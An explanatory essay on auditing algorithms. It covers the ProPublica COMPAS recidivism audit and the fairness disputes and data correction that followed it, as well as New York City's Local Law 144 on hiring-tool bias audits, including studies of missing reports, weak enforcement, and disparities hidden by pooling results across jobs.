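In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published an audit of COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. ProPublica also released its records, code and a long description of its method so that anyone could check the result. Many people did, including the vendor. They found one clear mistake in the data. They also disagreed about what fairness requires, which correcting the data could not settle.

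### The Broward County records

Northpointe, now called equivant, sold COMPAS. According to *Machine Bias*, the ProPublica news story that presented the findings, the scores come from the answers to 137 questions, which defendants give or officials take from criminal records. Northpointe told the reporters its formula includes factors such as education and employment, but it kept the calculations secret, so the reporters compared the scores with what happened to the defendants afterwards.

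ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes each step of the analysis. The reporters chose Broward County, Florida, partly because the state has strong open-records laws. Through a public records request to the county sheriff, they obtained the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 people scored before trial, because the county mainly uses COMPAS to decide whether to release defendants before trial. They then downloaded about 80,000 criminal records from the county clerk's website and matched them to the scores by name and date of birth. They checked 400 random cases and found that 3.75% were matched incorrectly because some records had the wrong name or birth date.

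Following Northpointe's guide for practitioners, ProPublica defined reoffending as a new arrest within two years. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, with 5 to 7 labelled "medium" and 8 to 10 "high". ProPublica counted both labels as a flag. It then removed, or meant to remove, everyone with less than two years of follow-up, and arrived at these counts:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
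| No new arrest, rated low | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new arrest, flagged | 805 | 349 |
| New arrest, rated low | 532 | 461 |
| New arrest, flagged | 1,369 | 505 |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Share of flagged people with a new arrest | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, the tool had flagged Black defendants as higher risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Among people who did reoffend, it had rated white defendants as low risk far more often than Black defendants.

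Northpointe analysed the same data and "unequivocally" rejected that conclusion, according to equivant's *Response to ProPublica*. Its defence relies on the last row of the table. 63% of flagged Black defendants and 59% of flagged white defendants reoffended, so a flag meant about the same risk in both groups.

### Why both sides could be right

Both claims are true of the same table. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used ProPublica's data to explain how that can happen. Her explanation starts from an identity that holds within any group:

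FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, the share of the group who reoffend. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who reoffend. FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates.

The identity comes from counting people. In a group of 1,000 defendants with a base rate of 0.5, 500 reoffend and 500 do not. A tool with an FNR of 0.4 flags 60% of those who reoffend, or 300 people. If its PPV is 0.6, those 300 are 60% of everyone flagged, so the tool flags 500 people in all, including 200 who do not reoffend. The FPR is therefore 200/500 = 0.40.

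If a second group of 1,000 has a base rate of 0.3 and the same PPV and FNR, the tool flags 180 of the 300 people who reoffend. Those 180 are 60% of the 300 people flagged in total, so the tool wrongly flags 120 of the 700 who don't reoffend, an FPR of 0.17. The FPR is more than twice as high in the first group, even though a flagged person is equally likely to reoffend in either group.

Equalizing the error rates would make the PPVs unequal. If the tool also had an FPR of 0.40 in the second group, it would wrongly flag 280 people there alongside the 180 it flagged correctly. Its PPV in that group would drop to 39%, against 60% in the first, and a judge would have to interpret the same flag differently depending on the defendant's group. Chouldechova's result shows that when base rates differ between groups, no tool can have equal PPVs, equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates,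 except in the unrealistic case where everyone flagged reoffends.

In ProPublica's records, the base rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If COMPAS had had the same PPV and FNR for white defendants as for Black defendants, then by the identity its false positive rate for white defendants would have been about 27%, still far below the 45% for Black defendants. So most of the gap ProPublica reported would appear even in a tool that passed Northpointe's test perfectly.

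The errors still have consequences for defendants. Chouldechova considered a hypothetical policy of heavier penalties for flagged defendants. If a court jailed flagged defendants for 30 days and released everyone else, at ProPublica's error rates defendants who would not have reoffended would spend an average of 13 days in jail if they were Black and 7 if they were white. She describes fairness as a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one, and a court can't use the identity to decide which of the two measures it should care about.

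The base rate is open to dispute because it counts arrests. If police arrest members of one group more readily for the same conduct, part of the gap between 51% and 39% comes from policing. Northpointe's test would not detect this because it uses the same arrests to decide whether a flag was correct.

### What others found in the records

In September 2016, a journal about probation published *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a reply to ProPublica by Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp. They downloaded ProPublica's data and code, said they appreciated the release, and made five objections.

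Two of Flores and colleagues' objections to ProPublica's analysis are fairly easy to answer. The first is that Northpointe developed the recidivism scale for people on probation or parole, while ProPublica studied defendants awaiting trial. But Broward County used the scale on defendants awaiting trial, and ProPublica wanted to know how it worked for them. The second is that ProPublica counted "medium" scores as a flag. ProPublica had already tried counting only "high" scores and found that Black defendants were then three times as likely as white defendants to be falsely flagged. Chouldechova also found that the imbalance persisted at a higher cut-off.

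Their complaint about statistical significance is stronger. ProPublica compared how well a high score predicted reoffending in each group and got a p-value of 0.0574, which means that if there were no real difference, one at least this large would still appear by chance almost 6% of the time. Researchers usually require less than 5%, and Flores and colleagues argue that a sample of over 10,000 needs a much stricter limit. ProPublica still concluded that the score performed differently by race, but its table of error rates does not depend on that calculation.

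The remaining objections are about the meaning of bias. Flores and colleagues argue that a gap in average scores is not bias, and that psychological testing has accepted standards for finding bias, based on whether a score predicts equally well for each group. They report that 29% of white and 35% of Black defendants with a low rating were arrested again. The figures were 53% and 56% for medium ratings, and 73% and 75% for high ratings. These results support Northpointe's view of fairness but don't refute ProPublica's error rates. Lowenkamp, a co-author, worked for the Administrative Office of the US Courts, which has its own risk assessment tool. A reader who suspects him of favouring such tools can download the same file and check the percentages.

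ProPublica's data contained a mistake that none of this work uncovered. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found it three years after the release by plotting defendants by the date of their COMPAS assessment. ProPublica had stopped collecting criminal records on 1 April 2016, so it had less than two years of follow-up for anyone assessed after 1 April 2014. It correctly dropped people assessed after that date who had not been arrested again, but it kept those who had.

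The mistake left 998 extra reoffenders in the file, 40% more than it should have had. Removing them lowers the two-year reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. The false positive rate does not change, because it is calculated only from people who did not reoffend, and Barenstein found little change in the false negative rate. But if the false negative rate stayed the same, the PPV for all defendants would fall from 61% to about 52%. So ProPublica's main finding still held after the correction, but the mistake had distorted the measure that Northpointe relied on. Flores and colleagues had used ProPublica's code to prepare their data, and Chouldechova had followed the same steps.

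Other researchers used the records to study questions that ProPublica had not asked. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid reported in 2018 that a predictor using only a defendant's age and number of previous convictions was about as accurate as COMPAS, which has 137 questions. A county can consider this result before paying for COMPAS. ProPublica's published error tables compared only Black and white defendants. *The Biased Algorithm* (2019), a law journal article, examined how COMPAS performed for Hispanic defendants.

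The secrecy of the formula limited all this work. Outsiders could check every figure in ProPublica's audit, but they could only make informed guesses about how Northpointe had calculated the scores. *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* describes an attempt to infer parts of the formula from public data. The results contradicted some of ProPublica's claims about how the tool works, and suggested that COMPAS scores may often be miscomputed. If so, some defendants may have spent longer in prison because of a clerical error.

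### What each kind of check requires

Reproducing a result requires both the audit dataset and the method, preferably as code. *Predicting Crime*, a case study for people learning data analysis, reproduces ProPublica's main table as an exercise, loading the file of 7,214 defendants and working through the published figures.

Reproducing an audit can confirm its arithmetic without revealing a bad sample. Anyone who repeats ProPublica's analysis on those 7,214 people will get the same error rates, because the 998 extra reoffenders are still included. Barenstein could trace the mistake because ProPublica had left the assessment dates in the file and had also released the larger file the sample came from. If an auditor publishes only the final, cleaned dataset, others can't see the decisions made in cleaning it.

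Disputing the measure can take much less data. The eight counts in ProPublica's table are enough to calculate the error rates, base rates and positive predictive value (PPV) for both groups, so a reader could reconstruct Northpointe's main defence without seeing any defendant's record. A reader could not have done this if ProPublica had published only the two error rates for each group, because the PPV also depends on the base rate.

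To repeat a method on another system, an auditor needs a written procedure and new records; the original data don't help. ProPublica's own audit repeated an earlier method. Its table of errors follows a 2006 study by Kevin Whiteacre of the Salvation Army, who examined a different risk tool among 532 men in a work-release programme. Whiteacre found that the tool wrongly classified 42.7% of African Americans as high risk, compared with 27.7% of white people, and urged other institutions to run the same simple check. Flores and colleagues likewise took their test for bias from earlier work on the federal courts' tool.

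The new records are usually harder to get than the method. Anyone could copy Whiteacre's procedure, but few people had a county's scores and arrest records to use it on. Before starting its audit, ProPublica asked Sarah Desmarais, who had reviewed 19 risk assessment tools with Jay Singh, about research on racial bias in such scores. She could not find any substantial set of US studies and told ProPublica that "the data do not exist". Desmarais and Singh had also found that, for most of the tools, only one or two US studies had examined whether they worked, and the tools' developers had often done those studies themselves.

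### How the COMPAS records became a benchmark

ProPublica assembled its Broward County records to audit one tool, but computer scientists came to use them as a general benchmark for new techniques. They would train a model on the records to predict reoffending, apply a method meant to make its predictions fairer, and report how much the gap between groups had shrunk. By 2019 the file was, in Barenstein's judgement, perhaps the most widely used dataset in research on algorithmic fairness.

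Bao and colleagues criticised this practice in *It's COMPASlicated*. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) summarises their argument that researchers use such data in a purely technical way, without considering how criminal justice works, and that readers may then take a technical result as a proposal for the courts. Bao and colleagues also listed problems with the data. A new arrest is a poor measure of a new crime, and there is no reliable record of actual crimes to correct it. The race labels may be wrong (in ProPublica's file, the sheriff's office assigned them). Other inputs, such as criminal history, may also be racially biased. A model could score perfectly on the benchmark by learning only whom the police in Broward County tend to arrest.

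*Beyond Incompatibility* accepts these concerns but still uses the COMPAS data, because it improves on an earlier method whose results came from them and needs the same data for a fair comparison. Most researchers who build on earlier work face the same choice, which helps to explain why a benchmark can stay in use after its faults are discovered. The paper at least labels its results as a technical comparison and warns that the data contain no reliable ground truth.

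Other papers omit such warnings. *Learning Fairness-aware Relational Structures* (2020) treats recorded reoffending as ground truth. *Towards Fair and Explainable AI using a Human-Centered AI Approach* (2023) describes the task as predicting whether a "convicted criminal" will reoffend, although the records are of defendants who were scored before trial and had not yet been convicted of the offence in question. ProPublica explains who these people were in its methodology, but a researcher can download the file without reading that explanation.

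The benchmark can also give unstable results. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) trained many models on the COMPAS data and found that error rates for each group varied widely from one model to the next. When it combined the models, accuracy matched the best published results and the gap in false positive rates between groups shrank to between 1.8% and 3%. Much of the literature reports far larger gaps, often from a handful of individual models. Some published improvements in fairness may therefore be due to chance in which model a researcher picked. The finding applies to new models trained on the data, so it does not refute ProPublica's charge against COMPAS itself.

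*Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of the data used in this field, calls the COMPAS dataset "extremely useful" for drawing attention to algorithmic fairness but identifies several limits to its continued use as a benchmark. It cites 2021 advice that researchers should stop using COMPAS to demonstrate new methods, because results taken out of context could mislead the debate about criminal justice.

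Reuse of this kind does real harm, mostly to research. It did not make ProPublica's audit any harder to check, and the benchmark's critics relied on the same openness to find its faults. A note attached to the file, explaining what the records measure, whom they cover and which errors people have since found, would prevent some of the misuse. As with other public benchmarks, though, nobody can recall the copies already in circulation.

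### What auditors themselves disclose

ProPublica's openness is unusual among auditors. For *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini identified 438 people and 189 organisations involved in AI audits, interviewed ten leading practitioners and collected 152 survey responses. Of the respondents, 82% thought the law should require disclosure of audit results, while 42% wanted the full code, method and results published and 39% wanted only the main figures published.

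In practice, few auditors in the survey shared their work. When 43 were asked for a link to their audit process, seven linked to any documentation and four to results. Several said that confidentiality agreements with clients prevented them from sharing more. Cathy O'Neil, who runs an auditing firm, said in her interview that clients would not hire her if she insisted on disclosure. Auditors can't easily publish while rivals promise clients secrecy, so Costanza-Chock and colleagues want the law to require everyone to disclose their main results and methods.

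A journalist who audits AI systems described giving the method, data and code to the organisation being audited, because it has every reason to look for mistakes and the findings are stronger if it can't find any. This approach suits outsiders who don't need the organisation's permission. Half of the independent auditors in the survey said they always disclose their results.

The survey also asked respondents to name the best auditors, and every auditor named by more than one respondent had published at least one audit. Costanza-Chock and colleagues take this as a sign that publication does not reduce trust. This is weak evidence, because respondents can hardly judge unpublished audits. Two of the paper's three authors are also among the auditors named.

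Publishing an audit lets readers judge the auditor's independence. The hiring software company pymetrics presented an audit of its product, with the full method and results, at an academic conference. Many members of the conference community signed an open letter objecting that the company promoted the work as a "third-party audit" although it had paid for the audit and several of its employees were co-authors. They could object because the paper listed its authors and disclosed the funding.

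Only 56 of the survey's 152 respondents had worked on an audit, and most respondents were in the United States. The survey also predates New York City's requirement for hiring audits, which took effect in 2023. Only 7% of auditors said they used a standard framework and set of tools, which helps explain why published methods are seldom repeated. The rest mostly built their own, often for a single type of system, so even a fully documented procedure might not suit the next auditor's case.

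### The tools that auditors share

An auditor can also publish a method as software for others to run. Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, interviewed 35 practitioners and collected 390 tools for AI audits, counting checklists and statements of principle as tools. They sorted the tools by the stage of an audit at which people use them. The counts below add up to more than 390, and the paper's text gives slightly lower numbers for most stages, but the pattern is the same.

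| Stage of the audit | Tools | What the tools help with |
|---|---|---|
| Harms discovery | 45 | Finding systems and harms that need an audit |
| Standards | 194 | Choosing principles, checklists and documentation |
| Transparency infrastructure | 13 | Getting controlled access to a company's models or data |
| Data collection | 43 | Gathering evidence without the company's help |
| Performance analysis | 126 | Measuring accuracy and fairness, explaining outputs |
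| Audit communication | 2 | Presenting results to a wider audience |
| Advocacy | 14 | Organising a response to the harms found |

Auditors have plenty of help with calculating fairness measures but very little with the stages before and after. ProPublica spent much of its effort obtaining scores from a sheriff's office and matching them to a clerk's records. Practitioners told Ojewale and colleagues that this is normal. A government auditor said that 90% of the work was figuring out what a dataset's tables and columns meant and whether it made sense to join them. In their survey, Ojewale and colleagues found no tool designed for that job. Journalists who collect data from websites usually have to write their own programs, which break whenever a site changes.

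Nearly 78% of the tools in the study were free and open-source. The true share is probably lower, because the study looked mainly at publicly listed tools. About three-quarters of the data collection tools were open, compared with a quarter of those that give access to a company's models or data. For-profit companies built most of the access tools, and some auditors distrusted these tools because the company decides what to show. One civil society auditor complained that access usually goes to people willing to say nice things about the technology.

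Among the performance analysis tools, 30% were proprietary, as were 42% of the tools said to explain a model's outputs. Even if an auditor who uses one of these publishes every input and result, readers won't know how the software produced the results. Several practitioners wanted open data and tools so that others could inspect them. But open code does not guarantee a sound method. SHAP, the most popular performance analysis tool on the code-sharing site GitHub, estimates how much each input contributed to a model's output. Anyone can read its code, but Ojewale and colleagues cite research arguing that its values are easy to misuse and may be unsuitable for telling people how to change a decision about them.

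Auditors who collect their own data also face legal risks. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers who were auditing its advertising with data that users had volunteered. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act has no clear exemption for public-interest research, and one journalist described the amount of legal work needed to launch a single tool as "insane". When these auditors publish their methods, they also tell the audited company exactly how they got the data.

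Ojewale and colleagues also found no registry of audit reports. Without one, an auditor who wants to repeat a published method, or check whether anyone has found a fault in it, has to know where to look. For instance, Barenstein's correction appeared in a separate paper, so a researcher who downloads the original file from ProPublica could easily miss it.

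## What published bias-audit summaries show and hide

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain hiring software to have an independent auditor test it for bias every year and to post a summary of the results. The city was the first jurisdiction to require this for commercial software. A summary can reveal a disparity across all the applicants the auditor counted. But the auditor may combine different jobs, or even different companies, in one figure, which can hide a large disparity in one of them. Each employer also decides for itself whether the law covers its software.

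### What Local Law 144 requires

The New York City Council passed the law in 2021, and the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection wrote the detailed rules and enforces them. Its guide for employers, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), sets out the main requirements.

The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI to make a prediction or classification about a candidate, provided it "substantially assists or replaces" the employer's own judgement. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that, under the city's rules, a tool does so if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached on other grounds. The law applies from the first screening onwards, but only to people who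 have applied for a specific job linked to an office in the city or who are up for promotion. An employer can use the same software to search a résumé bank or invite applications without having it audited.

Whether a tool needs an audit therefore depends partly on how the employer uses it. An employer needs an audit if it gives the tool's score half the weight and the interview and references a quarter each, but not if it uses the same software and gives the score and the interview equal weight. Outsiders cannot see these weights, and the law has no formal procedure for challenging an employer's conclusion that it is exempt.

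The auditor must not work for the employer or the vendor, have helped develop or use the tool, or have a significant financial interest in either company. The city keeps no list of approved auditors. A vendor may arrange an audit of its own product, but the employer remains responsible for making sure a valid audit exists.

For each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two, the auditor calculates the selection rate and the impact ratio, which is that rate divided by the highest group's. If the tool gives scores, the auditor may instead use a "scoring rate", the share of a group that scores above the median. The scoring rate can miss a disparity among the people who get interviews. Suppose half of the men and half of the women score above the median, but nearly everyone in the top tenth is a man. If the employer interviews only the top tenth, nearly all the interviews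 go to men, but the impact ratio is still 1.00. The law does not require figures on age or disability, so an audit that satisfies it could leave out the disparity Derek Mobley alleges against Workday.

Auditors normally use records from real applications. They can pool records from several employers, even if the jobs are not similar. An employer may rely on the pooled audit if it contributed its own records or is using the tool for the first time. If there are too few records, the auditor may use test data. The city has set no standards for test data, but the summary must explain where it came from. An auditor may not guess anyone's race or sex from other information. The auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

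The employer then posts the summary in the employment section of its website, or links to it from there. The summary must give the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of people whose race or sex is unknown and, for each group, the number of applicants, the rate and the impact ratio. Employers must also notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool.

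Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. It does not require an employer whose audit suggests discrimination to change the tool or stop using it, although other discrimination laws still apply. New York City has no central repository of the summaries, so anyone who wants to compare employers has to search their websites one at a time.

### Why a missing report proves nothing

*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) describes how 155 Cornell University students searched for bias-audit summaries in autumn 2023. Acting as job seekers, they spent up to 30 minutes per employer checking its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. The 391 employers were a random sample drawn mostly from companies that had recently hired Cornell graduates, so the results are weak evidence about warehouse or restaurant jobs.

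The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Only 11 employers had posted both. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted a report. Several employers had posted the same report as their vendor, which left only 13 different reports.

The figures do not show that about 95% of employers were breaking the law. Wright and colleagues give seven possible reasons why the students found nothing. An employer may not use such a tool, may not have heard of the law, may have decided that the law does not cover its tool, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may also have had an audit and withheld it, posted its documents where they are hard to find, or notified candidates by email or post. The students did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices sent only after an application.

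Some of these reasons are lawful and others are not, so an outsider cannot tell whether the employer is obeying the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". When they surveyed the employers, 23 of the 26 that completed the survey said the law did not apply to them. Another said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City. Two supplied reports that the students had missed, which shows that even a trained searcher can overlook a posted audit.

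Of the 386 impact ratios in the posted reports, only nine were below 0.8, the level below which the four-fifths rule calls for scrutiny. This could be because the tools are fair, or because employers with bad results kept them private. Suppose 100 employers have had an audit, and 40 of the audits contain a ratio below 0.8. If 15 of the 60 employers with good results post them, but only two of the 40 with bad results do, about 12% of the posted reports contain a low ratio, compared with 40% of all the audits.

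Some evidence suggests that employers withhold bad results. One employer in New York took down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups before the students began their search, though others had archived it. The employer did not answer when Wright and colleagues asked why, and it may have stopped using the tool. In a companion study by Groves and colleagues, several auditors said that clients had paid for audits of tools covered by the law and then declined to post them. Auditors also said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall short of the four-fifths rule. These are the impressions of people who sell audits, and researchers cannot check them without the unposted reports.

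An employer can also avoid publishing a bad result by avoiding the audit. If it expects its tool to do badly, it can give the tool's score slightly less weight in its hiring policy and conclude that it needs no audit. That might reduce the tool's influence on hiring, or it might change only the wording of the policy.

Across all the reports they posted, employers left out 20% of the impact ratios under the 2% rule, mostly for Indigenous groups. One audit, of the company Lendlease, gave no impact ratios by race. The rule exists because figures for small groups are unreliable, but it means that the groups an employer sees least often may never appear in its audits.

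### The state's audit of the city's enforcement

A regulator can demand documents that students cannot, so it could find out which employers are breaking the law. In December 2025, the office of State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published an audit of how the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced Local Law 144 between July 2023 and June 2025. The audit called the enforcement "ineffective".

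The department relied mainly on complaints, which it asks people to make through its website or the city's 311 phone line. DLA Piper reports that 75% of the state auditors' test calls about hiring tools never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that an operator told one caller to take the complaint to the employer. The department asks people who complain to name the tool, but an applicant who never received a notice is unlikely to know its name.

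The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The state's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, concerning the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the public posting. The state's auditors concluded that city staff had not followed their own enforcement workbook or asked the city's technology office for help. Nobody has tested the possible violations in a full investigation, but 17 is still far more than the one problem the city found.

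The department took the 32 companies from lists of posted audits compiled by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). Because the summaries were public, researchers could list them and the state's auditors could check the city's judgement against the same documents. But every company on those lists had posted something, so the review could not catch an employer that had illegally posted nothing.

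The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that limited resources forced it to rely on complaints. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. Among other things, it promised to record complaints properly, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, consult the technology office, and use interviews and demonstrations of the tools. Timko and Schmidt report that it declined to investigate why it receives so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to fully investigate all the possible violations the state had identified.

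The department's first argument is weak. If most complaints never reach it and staff review only companies that have posted an audit, the department will see little evidence of violations however common they are. Wright and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the law gives the department no power to investigate proactively, while the state's auditors concluded that it may do so but rarely does. The department's reply helps to settle this disagreement, because it blamed a lack of resources, which suggests that it could look for violations if it had the staff.

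New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) requires further study of how algorithmic tools and automated hiring tools affect employees.

### How pooling hides a disparity

A full and honest summary can still hide discrimination if it combines the results for several jobs. In this invented example, a company uses a tool to fill two jobs, and each job attracts 100 white and 100 Black applicants.

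| | White applicants selected | Black applicants selected | Impact ratio of the less selected group | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 80 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.63 (Black) | 4.4 |
| Job B | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.67 (white) | 2.8 |
| Both jobs together | 120 of 200 | 110 of 200 | 0.92 (Black) | 1.0 |

The tool selects far too few Black applicants for job A and far too few white applicants for job B. When the auditor combines the results for both jobs, the two disparities nearly cancel out. Under Local Law 144, the company could post an impact ratio of 0.92, and nobody reading its website would know that Black applicants for job A had much worse chances than white applicants.

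The last column tests whether a difference is larger than chance would easily produce. The formula is

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

where s₁ and s₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants in each group, and p is the selection rate for both groups together. In job A, the rates differ by 0.30. The tool selects 130 of the 200 applicants, so p is 0.65 and the bottom of the fraction comes to about 0.0675. Dividing 0.30 by 0.0675 gives 4.4.

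A z further from zero than 1.96 meets the usual 5% standard for statistical significance. If both groups had the same chance of selection, a z as large as 4.4 would occur only about once in 100,000 times. The test matters because the impact ratio doesn't account for how many people applied. If only ten people from each group had applied for job A and the tool had selected eight and five, the ratio would still be 0.63, but z would be 1.4 and the difference could easily be due to chance.

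Pooling results across jobs can hide a disparity even when the same group is disadvantaged in every job. Suppose a tool selects 18 of 20 white applicants and 56 of 80 Black applicants for one job, and 32 of 80 white applicants and 6 of 20 Black applicants for a second job that is harder to get. The impact ratios for Black applicants are 0.78 and 0.75. Across both jobs, the tool selects 62 of 100 Black applicants and 50 of 100 white applicants, because most of the Black applicants applied for the one that was easier to get. A reader of the pooled figures would think that the tool favoured Black applicants.

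Pooled results can also show a disparity when no single job has one. An employer might select 80% of applicants of each race for one job and 40% for another. If 80 of 100 white applicants apply for the first job, 80 of 100 Black applicants apply for the second, and the rest of each group apply for the other job, the pooled selection rates are 72% and 48%, and the impact ratio is 0.67. Results for each job would protect this employer from a false accusation of bias.

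### What pymetrics' records revealed

Records from pymetrics, which paid for and helped to write an audit of its own hiring software, show that the problem occurs in practice. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4,197,168 applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

Applicants for these jobs played online games meant to measure traits such as willingness to take risks, processing speed and planning ability. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random people in its database. The model gave each applicant a score from 0 to 1, and pymetrics normally recommended those who scored above 0.5. On average, about 42% of the applicants for a position did not get a recommendation. Bommasani and colleagues count these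 applicants as rejected, because a position had about 2,400 applications on average and recruiters were unlikely to look at applicants who weren't recommended.

Pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model before using it. The earlier audit of seven models found that they were constrained during training to avoid adverse impact. Pymetrics' own researchers later reported that, across all applications, there were no group differences that would call for scrutiny.

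The new study reproduces that reassuring result. Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The impact ratio is therefore 0.90 for Black applicants and higher for the other groups, so none falls below 0.8.

But US guidelines on employee selection measure adverse impact job by job, so Bommasani and colleagues repeated the calculation for each position. They counted a position as having adverse impact if a group's selection rate was less than 80% of the most selected group's and the difference was statistically significant. Of the 772 positions with enough data on race to test the results for Black applicants, 82 (10.6%) met both conditions. Those positions received about 26% of all applications from Black applicants. For Asian applicants, the figures were 5.3% of positions and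 about 15% of applications.

Testing hundreds of positions will produce some significant differences by chance. The 10.6% figure includes a standard correction for this, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged positions to 5%. Without the correction, the figure would be 17.6%. A regulator investigating a single employer might reasonably use the uncorrected test for that employer's job, but a researcher counting flagged positions across all of a vendor's jobs should not.

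Bommasani and colleagues calculate that the models would have recommended 11,513 more applications from Black applicants in the flagged positions if they had recommended them at the same rate as applications from the most selected group. Those positions received 39,986 applications from Black applicants, so the average gap was about 29 percentage points. Averaged over all applications from Black applicants, three-quarters of which went to other positions, the shortfall is only about seven points. Black applicants' overall rate would have had to be nearly 12 points below white applicants' to fail the four-fifths rule.

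Grouping similar jobs still hid adverse impact in individual positions. Among computer and mathematical jobs, the overall ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, just above the 0.8 threshold, although about one in six positions had adverse impact on them. Architecture and engineering was the only occupational group whose combined ratio fell below 0.8, and it did so for both Black and Asian applicants.

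Missing data limit these results. About 60% of applicants did not report their race, and nearly 1,000 positions had too little data to test for adverse impact on Black applicants. Bommasani and colleagues expect they undercounted the people affected, which is likely because they counted nobody in the untested positions. But the share of positions with adverse impact could be higher or lower than 10.6%, because applicants who reported their race may differ from those who did not. Many applicants also lived in other countries, where US standards may not apply.

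The study does not establish that any employer broke the law. Bommasani and colleagues could not tell whether the rejected applicants would have done the job well, how recruiters used the recommendations, or whether a less discriminatory model was available. A tool that reads résumés might behave differently from one that scores games.

The records also revealed a problem that an audit of one employer could not detect. Of the 522 people who applied for exactly ten positions, 4% were recommended for none of them, more than would be expected if the decisions were independent. Applicants could play the games only once every 330 days, so different models kept assessing the same results. In a simulation, applicants had to apply for 25 positions before their risk of getting no recommendations fell below 0.1%, compared with ten if the models' decisions had been independent. Each employer might publish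 an accurate summary that looks fair even if all of them rejected the same person.

Bommasani and colleagues could do this work because pymetrics gave them the records under an agreement, which the researchers published with the paper. The company could review a draft for 30 days and remove its confidential information, but it could not veto the findings. It could ask for another 30 days to file a patent application. The researchers promised not to pass the records on and to delete them within 24 hours of the agreement's end, which they give as 31 December 2025. The paper appeared at a conference in June 2026.

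This arrangement protected the findings from the company but prevents other researchers from checking them, unless pymetrics or its new owner shares the records again. An error like the one in ProPublica's files, which anyone could download, would be much harder to find in the pymetrics study. Bommasani and colleagues also worry that their results will discourage other vendors from sharing data voluntarily, and they ask legislators to consider requiring vendors to give researchers access.

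### What a summary would have to contain

To detect a case like job A, an outsider needs the number of applicants and the number selected in each group for each job. Anyone can calculate the impact ratio and z from these four numbers. Local Law 144 already requires counts and rates for each group, so the auditor would not need new calculations but would have to keep the jobs separate. The department's guide does not require this, and Bommasani and colleagues note that the city's worked example appears to merge all the data.

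To help readers interpret those numbers, the summary should also state how many applicants for each job did not report their race or sex, because if few reported it, the ratio may not represent everyone. It should also give the cut-off the employer actually uses. If the employer interviews only the top tenth, readers need to know who was in the top tenth as well as who scored above the median.

Results for jobs with few applicants are harder to publish, because the counts might identify individuals and the ratios mean little. An auditor could instead report how many jobs had enough applicants to test, how many did not, and how many failed both the four-fifths rule and the significance test. Bommasani and colleagues reported their results in this form without naming any employer. A reader who sees "82 of 772 positions" learns that there is a problem and can ask which jobs are involved, but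 an applicant still cannot tell whether to avoid a particular job.

Requiring more detailed reports would not solve the problem of missing ones. Wright and colleagues propose a central repository with a standard format, and they would define covered tools by the software's purpose rather than by how much weight the employer claims to give it. The city could also require every large employer to declare whether it uses a tool that scores or ranks applicants. A regulator can't investigate an employer for saying nothing, but it could investigate a false declaration. Finding people whom the same vendor's models reject everywhere would still require records that track applicants across employers.

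### The risk of lawsuits

Employers object, with some reason, that such reports would give evidence to anyone who wants to sue them. Local Law 144 has no safe harbour that would legally protect companies that disclose a problem. A single continuing violation of the law can be fined up to $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and Wright and colleagues point out that a discrimination case can cost much more. Since the city has rarely enforced the law, a company's lawyers might sensibly advise it to risk the fine.

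The legal risk in New York has probably increased since that study. The federal government has turned away from cases about unintentional discrimination, but in December 2025 the state wrote into its human rights law that a practice can be discriminatory because of its effects alone. National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* warns employers that continuing to use a tool after an audit has shown such effects may be risky. An employer can still defend the tool by showing that it is job-related and necessary for the business, and that no less discriminatory alternative would meet the same need.

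Reporting by job would add to employers' worries. A company with 200 jobs will probably have a few low ratios by chance, and a lawyer could cite only the worst one. The auditor can reduce this risk by publishing z for every job and stating how many jobs were tested, but the company would still have to pay to defend a weak case.

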